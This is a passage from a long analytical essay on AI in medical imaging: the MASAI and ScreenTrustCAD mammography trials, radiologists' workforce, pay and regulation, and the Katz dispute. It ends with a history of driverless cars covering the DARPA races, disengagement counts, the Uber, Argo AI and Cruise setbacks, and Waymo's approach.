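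Google's partners have since put the system into routine use. After it had screened 600,000 people at 45 sites in southern India, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) checked its results for about 1 percent of them in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. Its sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0 percent and its specificity 96.4 percent. It graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, which also leads to a referral, so nobody with severe disease went without one. About half of the patients it graded as severe did not have severe disease, as expected when fewer than 4 percent of patients have it. The accuracy figures exclude the 13 percent of patients whose photographs nobody could grade, so picture quality was still a problem, though apparently a smaller one than in Thailand.

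The trouble in the Thai clinics delayed the technology but didn't stop its use. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the system had provided more than a million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia. These screenings are weak evidence about whether AI replaces workers. With one retina specialist for every 22,500 Thais with diabetes, the software mostly does work that specialists had no time to do.

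### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers at Lund University tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI.

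In the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated the scores so that each would apply to about a tenth of mammograms.

| Risk score | Share of mammograms | Readers | Help from the software |
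|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | About 70 percent | One radiologist | The score only |
| 8 or 9 | About 20 percent | One radiologist | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | About 10 percent | Two radiologists | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |

The software also flagged the riskiest 1 percent of mammograms, and radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists saw the scores from the start but were told to read each mammogram before turning on the software's marks. Sixteen radiologists took part, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. The software failed to process 342 mammograms, which then went to the standard two readers.

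| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed after screening missed them | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Specificity | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

The 44 percent saving in readings follows almost entirely from the design. If nine-tenths of mammograms get one reader and a tenth get two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a saving of 45 percent. The researchers had to find out whether dropping so many second readings was safe. The saving in hours was probably smaller, because the dropped readings were of lower-risk mammograms, which are likely quicker to read.

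With AI, the radiologists found 29 percent more cancers (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51 percent) and had almost the same number of false alarms. But finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers.

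*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or 12 percent fewer with AI. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect of AI could be anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more.

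The trial still succeeded, because it tested for non-inferiority. The researchers had set out to show that reading with AI was at most 20 percent worse than double reading, and they narrowly met that target, since the unfavourable end of the confidence interval was 18 percent worse. They didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. If the ratio had stayed at 0.88, the trial would have needed more than five times as many women to show a statistically significant reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, while *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction non-significant.

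Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the women in that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have come to light within two years, there would have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval implies only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have come to light later, for example at the next screening, or never. Even with no change in interval cancers, the 76 extra cancers alone would have raised sensitivity from 73.8 to about 78 percent.

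Many of the extra cancers were probably worth finding. Most were small invasive tumours that hadn't reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. The next round of screening should help settle the question, because if radiologists with AI found cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in that group next time. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told AuntMinnie that her team plans to look at this (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*; the headline reverses the interval cancer result).

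At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, and radiologists made every decision to call a woman back. The trial is strong evidence that AI can replace most second readings in a programme like Sweden's, but it didn't test whether AI can replace the first. In Korea, one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. A study there found 13.8 percent more cancers with AI and no significant change in callbacks, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review.

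Lång says that many Swedish regions have begun using AI in this way. Breast radiologists are scarce, and Jessie Gommers, the lead author of the final results, hopes the saving will let them "focus on other clinical tasks", as quoted in AJMC's *Change is Coming*. Other kinds of imaging may not show the same gains. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. Both involve looking for a short list of abnormalities in large numbers of mostly healthy people, which is only part of what radiologists do.

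### How radiologists use the advice

Hassidim and Chou report that, in studies with Britain's National Health Service, an experimental Google system identified 25 percent of the interval cancers that screening had missed. Unless the software works alone, a patient benefits only if a radiologist accepts its finding. In principle, a radiologist with AI should do at least as well as either would alone, but in practice they often don't.

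In 2023 the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues published an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The histories improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the predictions didn't consistently help, although they were good enough that they should have. Agarwal's team found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated its prediction as independent evidence even though it was based on the same X-ray.

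In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed data from 227 radiologists and 324 patients. He counted a radiologist as right when they agreed with a panel of five experts on whether a finding was present. Average accuracy was 90.09 percent without AI and 90.61 percent with it, so AI reduced mistakes by only about one in 19.

A radiologist who underuses good advice from an AI can easily do worse than the AI alone. Suppose that, out of 1,000 scans, the radiologist and the AI are both right on 800 and both wrong on 30. Only the AI is right on another 120, and only the radiologist is right on the remaining 50. The AI alone gets 920 right, and the radiologist alone gets 850. A radiologist who always knew which answer was right when the two disagreed would get 970. One who kept their own answer in a random half of the disagreements would get 885 on average. To beat the AI,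 the radiologist has to pick the right answer in more than 120 of the 170 disagreements, or about 71 percent.

Radiologists can also make the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray raises the chance of a tumour from 10 to 50 percent, multiplying the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. If the software also reports 50 percent, based on the same shadow, the radiologist's estimate should stay at 50 percent. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by nine again and arrives at 90 percent.

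Other studies have found that doctors trust software too much. Mousa describes a 2004 study in which 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with prompts from computer-aided detection software, and another group read the same mammograms without prompts. The group with prompts found about half of the cancers, and the group without them found 68 percent. The gap was widest for cancers that the software hadn't marked, probably because the specialists took the lack of a mark as reassurance. A 2011 review found that clinicians who received wrong advice from a system were 26 percent more likely to make a wrong decision than colleagues who received none.

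The same doctor can ignore good advice from the software on one scan and follow bad advice on the next. Telling doctors to trust AI more, or less, would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. They need a way to tell when the software is likely to be right and when their own judgment is.

Martin's results suggest that some radiologists use AI better than others. Less accurate radiologists gained more from it, as one might expect, since they had more mistakes to correct. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy, gained more. A radiologist who is right 90 percent of the time but feels 99 percent sure on average will probably dismiss the software too often. The effect is small, about half a percentage point of accuracy for a typical difference in calibration, and it just missed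 statistical significance when Martin gave every radiologist equal weight. It is also a correlation, so training radiologists to be better calibrated might not help them use AI.

Agarwal's team concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have them work on it together. The MASAI procedure falls between these two approaches. The risk score decided how many people read each mammogram, and the radiologists formed a first opinion before they saw any marks. That may be why they did much better than the radiologists who used the older software, but the new software is also more accurate, and the trial can't separate the two explanations. Lång's team is now running the software on the control group's mammograms to find out how the AI affected the radiologists' reading.

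### Reading without a doctor

A system that works without a doctor avoids the problem of how doctors use its advice, but nobody catches its mistakes. Such systems now work under strict conditions. For example, IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, is one of the few that US regulators allow to work without a doctor. According to Mousa, it accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, needs two sharp photographs, and must stop and refer the patient if glare or poor focus spoils them. Much the same refusals caused trouble in Thailand.

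Since 2022, European hospitals have been able to buy software that clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested such a program on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. It flagged 99 percent of the abnormal X-rays, but at that sensitivity it cleared only 28 percent of the normal ones. Because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays, the program could have spared radiologists from reading only about 8 percent of the total. It would save more work in a clinic with healthier patients.

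The best evidence for autonomous reading comes from mammography. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial reported in 2023, AI software and two radiologists all read the same women's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). AI alone was therefore non-inferior to two radiologists, although it might have found up to 7 percent fewer cancers. Fredrik Strand, the senior author, told AuntMinnie that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads" in breast screening.

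For reading screening mammograms, this is close to what Hinton forecast, and it came within his ten years. However, radiologists also read every mammogram in ScreenTrustCAD, so no woman depended on the software alone. A trial of full replacement would have to send some women home based on the software's result alone. It would then have to count their interval cancers, as the MASAI researchers did for the women in their trial. It would also need to be very large, because MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to rule out a 20 percent increase in these cancers, and a health service might reasonably want a stricter margin before it removes the last human reader. With a margin of 10 percent, a trial would need roughly four times as many women.

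## Radiologists' jobs, pay, rules and liability since 2016

The United States has more radiologists than it had in 2016, and employers pay them more and still struggle to fill vacancies. AI has not replaced them, possibly because they have too many other duties, demand has grown too fast, the law requires a doctor's signature, or the software is not good enough. Better software would remove only some of these obstacles.

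### Headcount, vacancies and pay

Quiroz-Gutierrez's figure of about 10 percent growth in a decade is at the low end of the estimates. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* (2026) summarises a study that counted 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022, 12 percent more than in 2010. That is just under 1 percent a year, barely faster than population growth. The American College of Radiology reports growth of 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, or 1.8 percent a year. The number of radiologists rose even though the share leaving the workforce each year increased from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022.

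One official series seems to contradict this. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 radiologists, radiologic tech workforce stats to know* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 31,960 employed radiologists in the year to May 2023. WageDex's *Career Outlook* gives the count from the bureau's May 2025 survey as 26,770, about a sixth lower, though it dates that figure to 2023 in one place. The survey leaves out the self-employed and many partners in private practices, and its estimates for small occupations can fluctuate. A real fall of that size would also be hard to reconcile with rising pay and thousands of advertised jobs.

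The recruitment site RadBoard.io listed 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. That is almost one for every five radiologists, but some of the listings may be duplicates, and others are for jobs that will fill quickly. The 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days, equal to about 4 percent of the workforce, are better evidence of a shortage. Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read images, but some of the evidence cited against it is about the technologists who take them. For example, Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports a shortage of about 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area.

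Estimates of radiologists' pay differ by more than $200,000:

| Figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, mean wage, May 2023 (from Becker's Hospital Review) | $353,960 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, median wage, May 2025 (from WageDex) | $420,860 |
| Average income, 2025 (from Mousa) | $520,000 |
| Medscape survey of doctors, average, 2025 (from Quiroz-Gutierrez) | $571,000 |

The figures differ partly because the bureau asks employers about wages, whereas surveys of doctors usually include the profits of those who own a share of their practice. Mousa puts the rise in pay since 2015 at 48 percent. Consumer prices rose by about 36 percent over the same decade, so real pay rose by roughly 9 percent, much less than radiologists' caseloads.

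Hospitals have also kept adding training posts. Mousa reports that they offered 1,208 in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a record and 4 percent more than the year before, and AuntMinnie (2026) reports further growth in 2026. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* explains that since 1997 the federal government has capped the number of posts it funds at the 1996 level. A hospital that expands beyond its cap has to find other money. Hospitals evidently thought the posts were worth paying for, though trainees also do a lot of useful work while they learn.

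Official projections don't show the job disappearing either. According to WageDex, the government expects the number of radiologists to grow by 2.7 percent between 2024 and 2034, slightly less than the 3.1 percent that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for all jobs. The American College of Radiology reports that a federal health agency expects the country to have 90 percent of the radiologists it needs in 2038. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) projects a workforce 25.7 percent larger in 2055 than in 2023, even if the number of training posts doesn't grow. That projection is based on past retirements and new entrants, so it isn't evidence of how AI will affect the workforce.

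Britain also has a shortage of radiologists. Its radiology workforce grows by about 3 percent a year, while demand grows by more than 5 percent, according to *The role of AI in mitigating the impact of radiologist shortages*. Over ten years, those rates would give each radiologist about 21 percent more work. Most British hospitals belong to a tax-funded national service, so American billing rules can't explain why Britain still needs radiologists.

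### The 36 percent study

People often say these jobs survived because radiologists do much more than read scans. Much of the evidence comes from one small study. For *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013), an observer followed 14 staff radiologists at three hospitals in and around Vancouver in the autumn of 2012. The radiologists spent 36.4 percent of their time interpreting images. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) gives the rest of the breakdown: 12.7 percent on deciding how to carry out scans other doctors had requested, 7.1 percent on personal time, and 43.8 percent on other work, such as supervising scans, performing image-guided procedures, teaching and advising colleagues. Other health workers interrupted them about six times an hour.

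The study is now 14 years old and covers only 154 hours of work. All the shifts began at 8 a.m. and ended by about 5 p.m., hours when the doctors who ask radiologists for advice are also at work. The team left out interventional radiologists, who spend much of their time on procedures. Including them would have made the share of time spent reading images even lower.

A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work entirely from home, see no patients and have little contact with other doctors. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he read 150 to 200 studies per night shift for ten years. Over a ten-hour shift, that is one every three or four minutes, which leaves little time for anything else. The average of 66.7 percent that Langlotz used is probably closer to the truth for the profession as a whole, but no single figure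 fits both night shifts like Chang's and daytime work at a teaching hospital.

Dhanoa and colleagues argued that on-site radiologists are hard to replace with off-site readers. If they are right, on-site radiologists' duties beyond reading scans protect their jobs, and software good enough to read scans alone should reduce demand for remote readers first. Published workforce counts don't separate remote readers from other radiologists, so a small fall in that demand could go unnoticed.

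### From film to digital

Reading images became much faster once before, when hospitals switched from film to digital in the early 2000s. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year of the switch, and no radiologists were laid off.

Mousa argues that slow reports discourage doctors from ordering scans, because an emergency doctor who has to wait three days for a report can't use it to decide what to do tonight. After hospitals went digital, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from emergency departments, and from 84 to 35 for patients who were admitted. Doctors then found new uses for scans. For example, whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans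 rose by 60 percent, more than the number of doctor visits could explain.

A 60 percent increase in the number of scans more than offsets a 27 percent gain in productivity, but offsetting a 98 percent gain would take nearly twice as many scans. Larger scans probably offset some of the rest. *The effects of changes in utilization and technological advancements of cross-sectional imaging* reports that at one institution, the number of CT and MRI studies rose by 75 percent between 1999 and 2010, while the number of images in them rose tenfold. The average study grew from about 110 images to 640, and each radiologist had to read 16.1 images a minute, up from 2.9.

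The example is imperfect because the productivity figures are Canadian and the growth in imaging is American. Scanners were also getting faster at the time, and workloads had been rising for years. AuntMinnie's *Rad workload shows double-digit increase* reports that the average US radiologist handled 13,900 procedures in 2003, about 25 percent more than in 1992. Digital images probably added to demand that was also growing for other reasons.

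### Where the recent demand came from

Caseloads rose by another 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the growth in demand partly to an ageing population and wider insurance coverage, and partly to AI tools that have made scans cheaper and faster.

A projection of future imaging allows a rough check of the ageing explanation. In *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*, Christensen, Drake and colleagues (2025) calculated how much imaging Americans would have in 2055 if people of a given age, sex and type of insurance kept having scans at the current rate. Imaging would be 16.9 to 26.9 percent higher than in 2023, depending on the type of scan. Population growth accounts for at least 73 percent of the increase and ageing for at most 27 percent. Spread evenly, the total increase is 0.5 to 0.75 percent a year, or about 4 to 5 percent over seven years. The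 true figure may be higher, because the large generation born after the Second World War has been reaching old age in those years, but even double that would explain less than half of the 25 percent.

Changes in insurance explain even less of the growth in imaging. Most people who gained coverage under the Affordable Care Act did so between 2014 and 2016, before this period began. Since then, older patients have been moving from traditional Medicare, where average CT use is 0.70, to Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative, where it is 0.40. Part of that gap may be because healthier people choose Medicare Advantage, but the move has more likely slowed the growth in imaging than sped it up.

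Most of the growth must therefore come from more scans per person, as it did after the switch to digital. Faster reading is an unlikely cause this time. Only about 30 percent of US radiologists routinely used AI in 2025, according to Issue Number One, a City University of New York journalism site. One radiologist who uses it, Andrew Moriarity, said it adds to his work because he has to check its output. Eric Christensen, who led the projections, told the site that emergency doctors with no time for a full examination find it easier to order a scan. Doctors also order scans to protect themselves against lawsuits.

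The switch from film is good evidence that demand can grow when reading gets faster, but it doesn't seem to be what has kept radiologists busy since 2018. We also can't count on the recent growth to continue. Christensen and colleagues project that if the trends in scans per person last until 2030, imaging in 2055 could be from 5.6 percent lower to 45.2 percent higher than in 2023, depending on the type of scan.

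### What US rules require

An American hospital that wanted software to read X-rays without a radiologist would need a product cleared by regulators, a way to get paid for the readings, and someone to cover the cost of mistakes.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears imaging software as either assistive or autonomous. With an assistive tool, a doctor must still read the scan and sign the report, and the maker only has to show that the tool performs as well as one already on the market. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that it will reject any scan that is blurred, comes from an unusual scanner or is otherwise one that it cannot read reliably. A developer who retrains a cleared model no longer always needs a new approval, although Mousa writes that one is required. The FDA now accepts change control plans, in which a developer describes in advance the changes it will make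 and how it will test them.

Clearance doesn't guarantee payment. Medicare and Medicaid require a licensed physician to make the final reading, so a hospital that let software read scans on its own would save the radiologist's time but lose the fee.

Malpractice insurance is also an obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, and Mousa reports that standard contracts now often limit cover to readings that a physician has reviewed. One insurer, Berkley, has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening system, avoided this obstacle by promising to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes if they follow the label's instructions. Other developers could do the same only if they were confident enough in their software to risk their company's survival.

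In October 2025 a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, asked the FDA to let companies with one cleared product release others of certain kinds without prior review, provided that they monitored them afterwards. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026). Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's reasons for refusing, which were that experience with one product doesn't show that a company can test the next one properly, and that radiologists can't be relied on to notice the software's errors because they often don't know the right answer themselves. For example, a suspicious spot on a mammogram may need a biopsy before anyone can tell whether the software was right.

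The decision against Harrison.ai's petition did little to protect radiologists' jobs, because the petition covered tools that help radiologists or sort their worklists. The company wanted to get more of these tools to doctors faster. Even if it had won, a doctor would still have had to read every scan.

### Safety or protection

Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that AI helps with only about 1 percent of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe and parts of Asia. It attributes the gap to regulation rather than technology. It also cites a possible shortage of 42,000 radiologists by 2033, which is more than the number now practising and hard to reconcile with the federal estimate that supply will meet 90 percent of demand.

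Regulation can't explain all of the low use of assistive tools. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone, so hospitals have many to choose from. In a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, only 19 percent of respondents who had begun using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

The FDA looked at every product it had cleared in one category over several years and found that it had put each one on hold during review, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from companies that already had a similar product on the market, so the reviews may have caught bad testing by experienced companies. But the FDA eventually cleared all of these products, so a critic could equally say that it delays every product and then clears it anyway. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, took the first view and said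 the process filters out algorithms that could harm patients, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

The payment rule is harder to defend as a safety measure, because no software could meet it. A developer can pass the FDA's test for autonomous tools by building a better product, but even software that read chest X-rays perfectly would not be a licensed physician, so the rule protects radiologists' work whether or not patients need the protection. The malpractice exclusions look more like a judgement about risk, because insurers have little reason to defend radiologists' jobs and would lose money by turning away safe business. But insurers may simply not have enough data to set a price.

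Rules probably do most to preserve radiologists' jobs in narrow tasks where software has already done well in trials, such as reading screening mammograms. For most other scans, nobody has yet shown in clinics that software can work alone, so abolishing the rules wouldn't make most radiologists redundant. As the software improves, more of the remaining jobs will depend on the rules.

### The Katz dispute

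Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks the rules are already the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he told a panel on 25 March 2026, "if we are ready to do the regulatory challenge." Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that he wanted AI to read breast scans first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones. His claim came weeks after Amodei's remark about radiology, but it carries more weight in one respect because Katz employs radiologists and could act on it.

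Another hospital chief on the panel, David Lubarsky, said that when the AI his hospitals use clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That rate is low partly because few women at a screening have cancer. If 50 in 10,000 have it, a program that cleared everyone would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000. Three errors would then mean that the software misses about 6 percent of cancers, which would be excellent. But if only 20 in 10,000 lower-risk women have cancer, the same three errors would mean that it misses 15 percent. The figure also leaves out false alarms.

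The radiologist Mohammed Suhail replied that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". He may well be right about most kinds of scan, but his claim is too strong for screening mammograms, because in the Stockholm trial AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists did. The Doctors Council (2026), a union whose members work in Katz's hospitals, said AI should strengthen physicians' judgement, not replace it.

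According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, Jack Brunner, who runs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, argues that replacing radiologists would do little to reduce the system's deficit. The system has a budget of $9.2 billion and expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years, but radiologists' labour makes up less than 1 percent of its costs. Replacing all of them would save less than $92 million, or under 8 percent of the deficit. This is a good argument against expecting AI to fix a hospital's finances, but it doesn't address Katz's claim that the software is good enough. Brunner's system also has a largely fixed income, so it could keep whatever it saved on radiologists without losing fees for their readings. Public systems like his and Katz's therefore have more reason than most hospitals to try replacing radiologists. Brunner doubts they can do so soon, because he thinks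 the technology isn't ready and expects lawyers and legislators to resist.

### Whether the forecast deterred trainees

Interest in radiology had fallen well before Hinton forecast that radiologists would soon be unnecessary, a prediction that could itself have caused a shortage by scaring students away. Diagnostic Imaging's *May match be ever your favor* shows that the number of US applicants dropped from 1,117 in 2009 to 680 in 2015, when almost 14 percent of training posts went unfilled.

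Students' interest in radiology then recovered just as Hinton's forecast became famous. The share of diagnostic radiology programmes that filled all their first-year posts rose from 93.4 percent in 2016 to 100 percent in 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *New data from Match 2018 underscore radiology's rebound*. Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, also found that competition for places increased sharply in those two years. An abstract from the *2023 ARRS Annual Meeting* attributes the recovery to a better job market. Job prospects seem to have influenced students more than Hinton's forecast did, though the recovery might have been stronger without it.

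Surveys do find that AI deters some medical students from radiology. *Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology* concluded that AI may put off one in six students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice. In a 2026 survey of 401 Canadian students and residents, summarised by the company blog RT Medical, 2.5 percent called AI "extremely influential" in their choice of specialty, and 57 percent said it had a slight or moderate influence.

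Radiology applications have fallen again recently. According to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, the number of applicants for 2026 was 15.5 percent below its 2023 peak, while applicants to all specialties fell by only about 2 percent over the same period. Fear of AI is a plausible reason, since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Competition is another, because there were two applicants for every post in 2023 and students may have decided that their chances were too poor.

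Any loss of applicants because of AI has so far hardly affected the number of radiologists, because there are more applicants than training posts. APDR expected about 2,030 people to apply for some 1,255 to 1,280 posts in 2026, and 35 to 40 posts, or about 3 percent, to go unfilled at first. If AI had already put off one in six potential applicants, about 2,440 people would otherwise have applied, and nearly all the extra ones would have been turned away. The forecast may still have changed who became a radiologist.

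## Driverless cars on public roads

Waymo's cars gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars do all the driving themselves, with occasional help from remote staff, whereas doctors still check nearly everything that imaging software produces. Optimists had expected such a service years earlier, and some sceptics had doubted that software could handle traffic at all.

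### What the early demonstrations showed

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. None got further than 7.4 miles along the 142-mile course. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and the winner, from Stanford University, averaged 19 miles an hour. However, the organisers had given the teams the route as a list of GPS points, and there was no traffic.

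In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other driverless vehicles and dozens of cars driven by professionals. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course of about 60 miles. They merged, parked and took turns at junctions, but met no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. By the rule of three, a single 60-mile run without a failure is compatible with an average of one failure every 20 miles.

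Google hired several of the leading engineers from these contests, including Urmson, and started its own project in 2009. Its founders chose ten difficult routes in California, each about 100 miles long, and challenged the team to complete every one without the person at the wheel taking over. The team succeeded in less than two years, but it could repeat a route until one run worked. A car that needs help every 50 miles on average has a 14 percent chance of covering 100 miles without any, so it would typically need about seven attempts per route. A taxi service can't repeat a trip until one works, and if its cars drove 10,000 miles a day at that standard, they would need help about 200 times a day.

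In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel. Google's engineers had shown that the car could manage a chosen trip on public roads, but they needed another five years to offer driverless trips to anyone who asked.

### Disengagement counts

Outsiders had few figures for judging how close the companies were to driverless operation. The most popular came from California, which required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions when the software stopped driving or the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

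Ranking companies by how far their cars drove between disengagements was a poor guide to how they would fare. In the year to November 2022, Cruise, owned by General Motors, reported one disengagement about every 96,000 miles, and Waymo reported one about every 17,000. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise never again carried paying passengers without a driver.

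One problem with miles per disengagement is that companies choose where to test. A car might disengage once every 50,000 miles on quiet roads and once every 1,000 miles in a city centre. A company that does 10 percent of its testing in the centre would report about 8,500 miles per disengagement. If it cut that share to 1 percent, it would report about 34,000 for the same car, although its engineers would learn less.

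Companies also decided for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company could improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. The count gives a hesitant merge the same weight as a narrowly avoided death. It also covers only driving with a person at the wheel, so it leaves out the driverless miles that matter most.

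### Uber, Argo AI and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was some 350 feet away and travelling at about 43 miles an hour. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 90 feet.

The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited another second because Uber's engineers had added a delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms. Cancer-screening programs also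 have to balance false alarms against missed cases, but they can send doubtful cases to a doctor.

The operator at the wheel of Uber's car was there to catch the software's mistakes, as the doctor was in medical screening, but she was looking at her phone. People who watch a system that usually works tend to stop watching closely, as breast-screening specialists did when software left a mammogram unmarked. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. It suspended testing for nine months, and in 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division.

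Argo AI had no such crash, but its backers, Ford and Volkswagen, closed it in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive said that profitable driverless cars in large numbers were still a long way off. Ford preferred to invest in driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner.

Cruise's decisive crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran into her. Few human drivers would have avoided her. But the car's software had lost track of her position and mistakenly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove about 20 feet further with the woman underneath.

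A car should usually pull over after a minor collision, and the engineers had evidently not prepared for a case where that was the worst thing to do. Cruise soon changed the software. It did itself more lasting damage by omitting the dragging from its first written report to federal regulators, which it later admitted was false. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

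Impatient owners hurt these companies at least as much as a lack of technical ideas did. Forecasts of when a technology will work seldom account for the chance that investors will give up first. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, did not give up, and Quartz reports that Waymo raised another $16 billion in 2026.

### How Waymo reached service

Waymo made driving easier to automate by limiting where its cars operate. In each city, it validates a limited area, opens it and then extends the boundary. Its service opened to the public in October 2020 in part of the Phoenix area, which has wide roads and little rain. San Francisco and Los Angeles followed in 2024, according to Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*.

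Its engineers map the area in detail before the cars carry anyone. The map records lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, so a car crossing a junction already has the layout and mainly needs to detect what is moving or has changed. The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. These sensors fail in different conditions. Cameras work poorly in the dark, for example, but lidar supplies its own light. If two sensors each missed one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. In practice the misses are partly related, since heavy rain affects both.

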